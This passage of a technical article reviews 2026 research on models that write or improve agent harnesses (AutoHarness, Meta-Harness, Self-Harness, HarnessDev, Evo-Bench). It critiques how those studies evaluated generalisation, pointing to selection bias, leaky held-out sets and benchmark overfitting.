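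ARC Prize gives no figures for the harm and doesn't say which tools Tufa Labs tried. The Duck still includes a segmentation tool for zooming in on parts of the board, so its builders did not leave everything to the model. Its success suggests that a small model can benefit from writing its own code, even though Flash-Lite did worse when it had to maintain a whole harness. Writing a short program for a specific problem may be easier than maintaining prompts, sub-agents, skills and notes, but the models and games differ too much between the two cases to test this explanation.

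The other prize winners give mixed evidence. The third-placed entry, forge, could generate several possible actions and choose between them, but its best run had these features turned off. The second-placed entry, Reki, kept a hand-written rule that favoured clicking on small, button-like shapes in rare colours.

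## Models that write harness code before the test

Hershey and Zhang wrote their harnesses for the Pokémon streams in advance, and a model can do the same. In a typical set-up, a model called the proposer writes or edits harness code, and a program runs an agent in that harness on a set of search tasks. The proposer receives the scores, and often logs of what the agent did, then writes another version. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers usually pick the version with the best score, freeze it and run it on the test tasks. The weights of the model inside the harness stay the same throughout.

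Write S(h, D) for the score of harness h on a set of tasks D. If the search produces harnesses h₁ to h_K, the researchers select

ĥ = the h_k with the highest S(h_k, D_search)

and the informative result is S(ĥ, D_test). The score on the search tasks is too high even if the code contains nothing specific to them, because picking the best of many versions also picks the luckiest. Suppose 60 harnesses each have a 75% chance of solving any of 89 tasks. If each harness runs once, the best score will be about 85% on average, although no harness is better than any other.

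### AutoHarness and illegal moves

Language models often lose games by making illegal moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that such moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in one chess competition. The Google DeepMind team had the same model write code to block illegal moves in 145 text games, including chess, blackjack and Sudoku.

The code for each game has one function that proposes a move and another that checks whether a move is legal. Gemini improves both in a loop:

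1. The code plays 10 copies of the game in parallel for up to 1,000 steps. Play stops if it makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. A component called the critic takes up to five of the failed steps and combines their error messages.
3. Gemini reads the errors and the old code and writes a new version. If the checker approved an illegal move, Gemini revises both functions. If the checker had rejected the move, Gemini revises only the function that proposed it.
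4. The search chooses which earlier version to refine next. It favours versions that make mostly legal moves but sometimes tries a less promising one.

The loop ends when every move is legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess. The team then ran the code from new random starting points, and every move was legal in all 145 games. For some games, they had deleted the list of available moves from the screen text so that the code could not copy it.

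In the main version, Gemini chooses each move during a match and the code only checks whether it is legal. If it isn't, the harness prompts Gemini again with a warning. The table shows average rewards on 16 one-player games.

| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without thinking | 0.635 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the move checker | 0.745 |
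| GPT-5.2 with high thinking | 0.844 |
| Code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no model | 0.870 |

In 16 two-player games, Flash with the checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. But Pro played without a checker and might have improved with one. These comparisons therefore change both the model and the harness, as the Pokémon comparison of April 2025 did. Flash's own improvement, from 0.673 to 0.745, shows the effect of the harness more clearly.

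The checker is task-specific because it contains the rules of one game, but it leaves the strategy to the model. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, Gemini has to choose among all 30, so a poor player will still play poorly. Hershey's navigator, by contrast, worked out Claude's route. The difference is smaller in some puzzles, such as Sudoku, where a legality check that rejects any digit clashing with one already on the board does part of the solving.

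For the last row of the table, the team let the code choose the moves as well. They changed the score that guides the search to 0 for an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the game's reward between 0 and 1. The search took 89.4 rounds on average and produced complete game-playing programs. These programs had a higher average reward than GPT-5.2 with high thinking, although GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs did better in three. The GPT-5.2 runs cost about $640, while the programs cost almost nothing to run.

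These programs show that Gemini can write good players when it gets enough feedback. Like the ALFWorld harness that never called its model, they don't measure how well the model itself plays. Each program works for only one game, so the tests cover new deals and starting positions of a familiar game, which is local generalization in Chollet's sense.

### Meta-Harness and its archive of earlier attempts

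*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, much more information about earlier attempts. Each harness the proposer has tried has a folder with the source code, the scores and a full log of prompts, tool calls and replies. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, far more than fits in a context window, so the proposer searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round.

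The logs seem to matter most. In a text-classification experiment, the median harness scored 34.6% on the search tasks when the proposer saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also got written summaries, and 50.0% when it had the full logs. The proposer can tell from a score that a harness failed, but it needs the log to find out where. In another search, two early versions combined changes to the program with changes to the prompt, and both did worse than before. The proposer identified the prompt changes as the likely cause, tested the program changes separately, and eventually found a safer edit that gave the best result of the run.

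The classification harness decides which labelled examples a model stores and sees before it classifies a new text. With GPT-OSS-120B as the classifier, the best harness scored 48.6% on test data from three datasets, 7.7 points more than the strongest hand-designed one, and used less than a quarter of the context. Against that hand-designed harness, accuracy rose by 16 points on criminal charges and 9 on diseases, but fell by 2 on chemical reactions.

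Lee and colleagues then tested the frozen harness on nine datasets not used in the search. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the same hand-designed harness as before. The lead is smaller than on the original three datasets, but the new ones were also easier, which left less room for improvement. This is fairly good evidence that the harness also works on other classification tasks.

The second experiment was on olympiad-level mathematics. The proposer wrote code that looks up similar problems in a collection of more than 500,000 solved ones and adds them to the prompt. It tried 109 versions of the code, using 250 problems to evaluate them. On 200 new problems, the selected version raised the average accuracy of five models from 34.1% without retrieval to 38.8%.

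Only four of the five models that Lee and colleagues call held-out were unseen, because they selected the harness by its results with the fifth, GPT-OSS-20B. This doesn't weaken the result, since the average gain on those four was about 5 points, slightly higher than across all five. More seriously, BM25, a standard keyword search, already gained 3.4 points. The automated harness search added 1.3 points to that, or fewer than three of the 200 problems per model. None of these retrieval runs is zero-shot in the 2020 sense, because the prompts contain worked solutions.

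For TerminalBench-2, the search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks. With Opus 4.6, the harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two hand-built harnesses the search started from. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the next-best reported agent, and both leads are equivalent to about two tasks.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for a harness on the same 89 tasks they used to score it. They treat the benchmark as a "discovery problem", in which the aim is to find a harness that does well on these particular tasks, and they argue that a separate test set would leave too few tasks for the search. They also point out that human teams repeatedly adjust their harnesses to the same benchmark. That makes the comparison with rival harnesses more reasonable, but the score still isn't evidence about new tasks. The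 team checked the code for leaked task names and other task-specific text, which would catch a stored answer but could easily miss a general-looking rule that happens to suit these tasks.

### Self-Harness and the limits of its held-out test

Meta-Harness lets a strong model write the harness for a weaker one. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model improve its own harness. They argue that each model needs a different harness because models fail in different ways, and that engineers can't keep rewriting harnesses by hand for every new release.

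Each round starts by running the agent on the held-in tasks and grouping its failures. Two runs go into the same group only if they failed the same check for the same underlying reason. For example, if two runs both ran out of time, but one kept repeating a broken command and the other never stopped exploring, they go into separate groups because they need different fixes. The model reads a summary of the groups and proposes several small edits to its harness, each aimed at one kind of failure.

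The system then tests every edited harness on the held-in tasks and on a second set that the proposer never sees. If Δ_in and Δ_out are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, it accepts an edit only when

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and at least one of them is positive.

The system merges the accepted edits and starts the next round. The table shows pass rates on the second set before and after the whole process. Each model began with a minimal harness and had a separate search for each benchmark. (AppWorld tests work across several simulated phone and web applications.)

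| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Zhang and colleagues call this set held-out, but their method uses its scores to choose which edits to keep. It is therefore a validation set, and this selection raises the final score on it. The acceptance rule also largely prevents results from getting worse, so nine improvements out of nine are less impressive than they sound.

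Part of MiniMax's 21-point gain on Terminal-Bench is probably luck. The team used 64 of the 89 tasks, and the percentages imply that 21 were in the second set, with two attempts at each. The rise from 40.5% to 61.9% on these hidden tasks is therefore a rise from 17 successes to 26 out of 42. On the tasks whose failures the model had studied, the pass rate rose only from 43.0% to 50.0%, and there is no obvious reason why edits should help more on hidden tasks than on the ones that prompted them. GLM-5's gain of almost 37 points on AppWorld, with 90 tasks in the second set, is too large to explain by luck.

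The edits are short. MiniMax's final Terminal-Bench harness includes instructions to create the required output file early, use the right format for images and change approach after 50 tool messages. On one task, the agent had spent its time exploring a dataset and left no answer file. With the new instructions, it wrote the file and read it back before stopping. This advice would help with a lot of office work, but especially on a benchmark where a missing file means automatic failure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accepted edits may reflect the failure patterns of a particular benchmark.

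### Benchmarks for harness writing

Two benchmarks from the late summer of 2026 compare models by the quality of the harnesses they write. *HarnessDev* (2026), by Wu, Zhang, Shi, Lei and 15 co-authors, gives six models the same weak but working harness. Each model first builds a complete harness from it (the Creation stage), then revises that harness using feedback from the tasks (the Evolution stage). The evaluation covers 2,207 tasks in four domains, which the models do not see during development. It counts the tokens an agent uses as well as its successes, so a model can't do well just by writing a harness that makes endless calls.

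The gap between a weak and a strong harness in *HarnessDev* was 14 points. Model-written harnesses reportedly fell short of mature human-built ones in coding and in search and research, but matched or exceeded them in writing and machine-learning experiments.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, separate the model that writes the harness from the model that works inside it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash does all the tasks, so differences between scores come from the harnesses rather than from how good each writing model is at the tasks. The writing model has 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours to improve a simple harness that can only run shell commands and submit an answer. It gets feedback from 160 tasks, and the final harness is tested on 448 others.

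The tasks come from five existing benchmarks and cover web search, difficult questions, office work, and general assistance. The table shows some of the nine models.

| Writer of the harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
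| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Human engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The last row combines three specialised harnesses, one for each domain, while each model had to write a single harness for all three domains, so coming within about a point of that row is a strong result. But search accounts for about 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6 points of improvement. The starting harness had no dedicated tools for searching the web or reading pages, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both, which would have been an obvious first step for a competent engineer.

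Huang and colleagues emphasise that the best models beat the human-built harness on general tasks, by 59.4 to 56.3. That is a difference of two tasks out of 64, and the team ran each experiment only once. The office results were much weaker, and the largest gain by any of the nine models was 3.3 points. The team suggest that the models had trouble discovering the specialised routines that office work needs.

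The way Huang and colleagues chose the tasks probably enlarged the gains. They ran 12 trial harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks and favoured those where better harnesses scored higher. This makes the benchmark more sensitive to harness changes, but a typical task would respond less to them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the trial harnesses. The first three are also the top three on the leaderboard, so the selection may favour tasks that suit their approach to writing harnesses.

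### Does the search only fit the benchmark?

An automated search can analyse failures and try new versions of a harness far faster than an engineer can. If the harness is then scored on the tasks used in the search, the search may just be a faster way to prepare for a known test. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) lists this among the main problems of self-improving agents, which can memorise patterns in the tasks instead of learning more general skills.

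*Doc2Harness* (2026) also argues that gains from revising a harness can't be separated from gains from allowing more search at test time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by giving every method five attempts per task. The scores below are averages for three models when no method could see the benchmark's own checks.

| Use of the budget | Score |
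|---|---|
| One attempt in the initial harness | 68.2% |
| Five separate attempts, with the model choosing one | 72.3% |
| Five attempts in sequence, each revising the last | 69.3% |
| One harness evolved over all tasks | 67.4% |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% |

Harness evolution did no better than a single attempt, while five separate attempts gained about 4 points. When the methods had access to which attempts passed the checks, five separate attempts reached 82.0% and the evolved harness reached 69.7%. The second comparison is less useful in practice because the methods select successful attempts with the same checks that determine the score, and a user with a new task would rarely have those checks.

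The equal-budget comparison also omits an advantage of harnesses. A search is paid for once, while making five attempts multiplies the cost of every future task by five. A company with thousands of similar tasks might therefore prefer an evolved harness even if it did slightly worse per dollar on the first 89. But the harness has this advantage only if its improvement carries over to new tasks, and the same study found no clear gain on its 34 held-out tasks.

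Meta-Harness and Evo-Bench do report gains on new tasks, and the difference probably comes largely from the harness each search started with. Evo-Bench's starting harness lacked web tools, so adding them helped on almost any search task, old or new. The starting harness on Terminal-Bench already solved more than two-thirds of the tasks, and success on most of the rest may have depended on the individual task or the model. A search can evidently find missing basic functions that are useful on other tasks, but there is much less evidence that it can improve a good harness on unseen tasks.

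Evo-Bench's test tasks come from the same five benchmarks as its search tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's harness is partly tailored to those benchmarks. It classifies each task by type and switches to a matching prompt and set of tools. It also has a separate procedure for each of the two office benchmarks. One records the page or spreadsheet cell each piece of evidence came from, and the other reopens and inspects every finished document. Both are sensible, but it would take a third office benchmark to show whether they are useful more widely.

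The mathematics result in Meta-Harness is modest evidence that a finished harness can help other models. Huang and colleagues also claim that their harnesses transfer between models, but they reran the search for each new model. Their results therefore show that the search works with several models, but not whether a finished harness does. Even rerunning the search had mixed effects. Qwen3.7-Max wrote a harness for GLM-5.2 that raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but lowered the general-task score from 73.4 to 46.9.

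*Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) uses a better design for this question. It keeps the test data out of the search, freezes the selected harness and reuses it with 17 other open models. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) offers a simple remedy for the problem in Self-Harness. It uses one set of tasks to find edits, another to decide which to accept and a third only for the final report.

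Lee and colleagues add that overfitting in code is easier to see than overfitting in a model's weights, because anyone can read a long list of special cases. Ding and colleagues' audit of the ALFWorld harness, with its table of object locations, supports this. Inspection helps less with an instruction such as "create the output file early", because a reader can't tell from the wording whether it reflects good working habits or how one benchmark is scored.

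### What people still choose

The people who set up a search still decide what counts as a better harness. In AutoHarness, when the goal changed from legal moves to legal moves plus reward, the search produced a complete player instead of a rule checker. Lee and colleagues asked for both accuracy and a short context, and the proposer found harnesses that traded one against the other.

People also pick the search tasks, which limits what a model can discover. Zhang and colleagues left out Terminal-Bench tasks that involve images or unstable websites, because the minimal harness could not handle images. This was reasonable for a controlled experiment, but it meant that no search could be rewarded for adding image support. They also marked in advance which parts of the harness the model could edit, with separate places for advice on starting a task, checking the result and recovering from errors,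 each of which is a small hint about what a good harness contains.

Useful feedback usually depends on someone writing reliable checks. When GPT-5.4 had to judge its own attempts on Terminal-Bench, harness evolution lowered its score from 75.3% to 69.7%. Games suit harness evolution better because they supply detailed feedback by design. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* found that revising the harness for each task beat repeated attempts in a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games. These gains come from adapting to the game being played, much as Gemini and Astra did during their runs. They don't show that the finished harness would help in a different game.

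In Evo-Bench, doubling the limits on time, rounds and steps improved the harnesses written by both models tested this way. More rounds did not always help, since several models found a good version early and then damaged it with later edits. GPT-5.6 Sol used all 20 rounds and cost more than $500 in model fees for writing the harness alone. GLM-5.2 cost less than $40 and finished 2.8 points behind.
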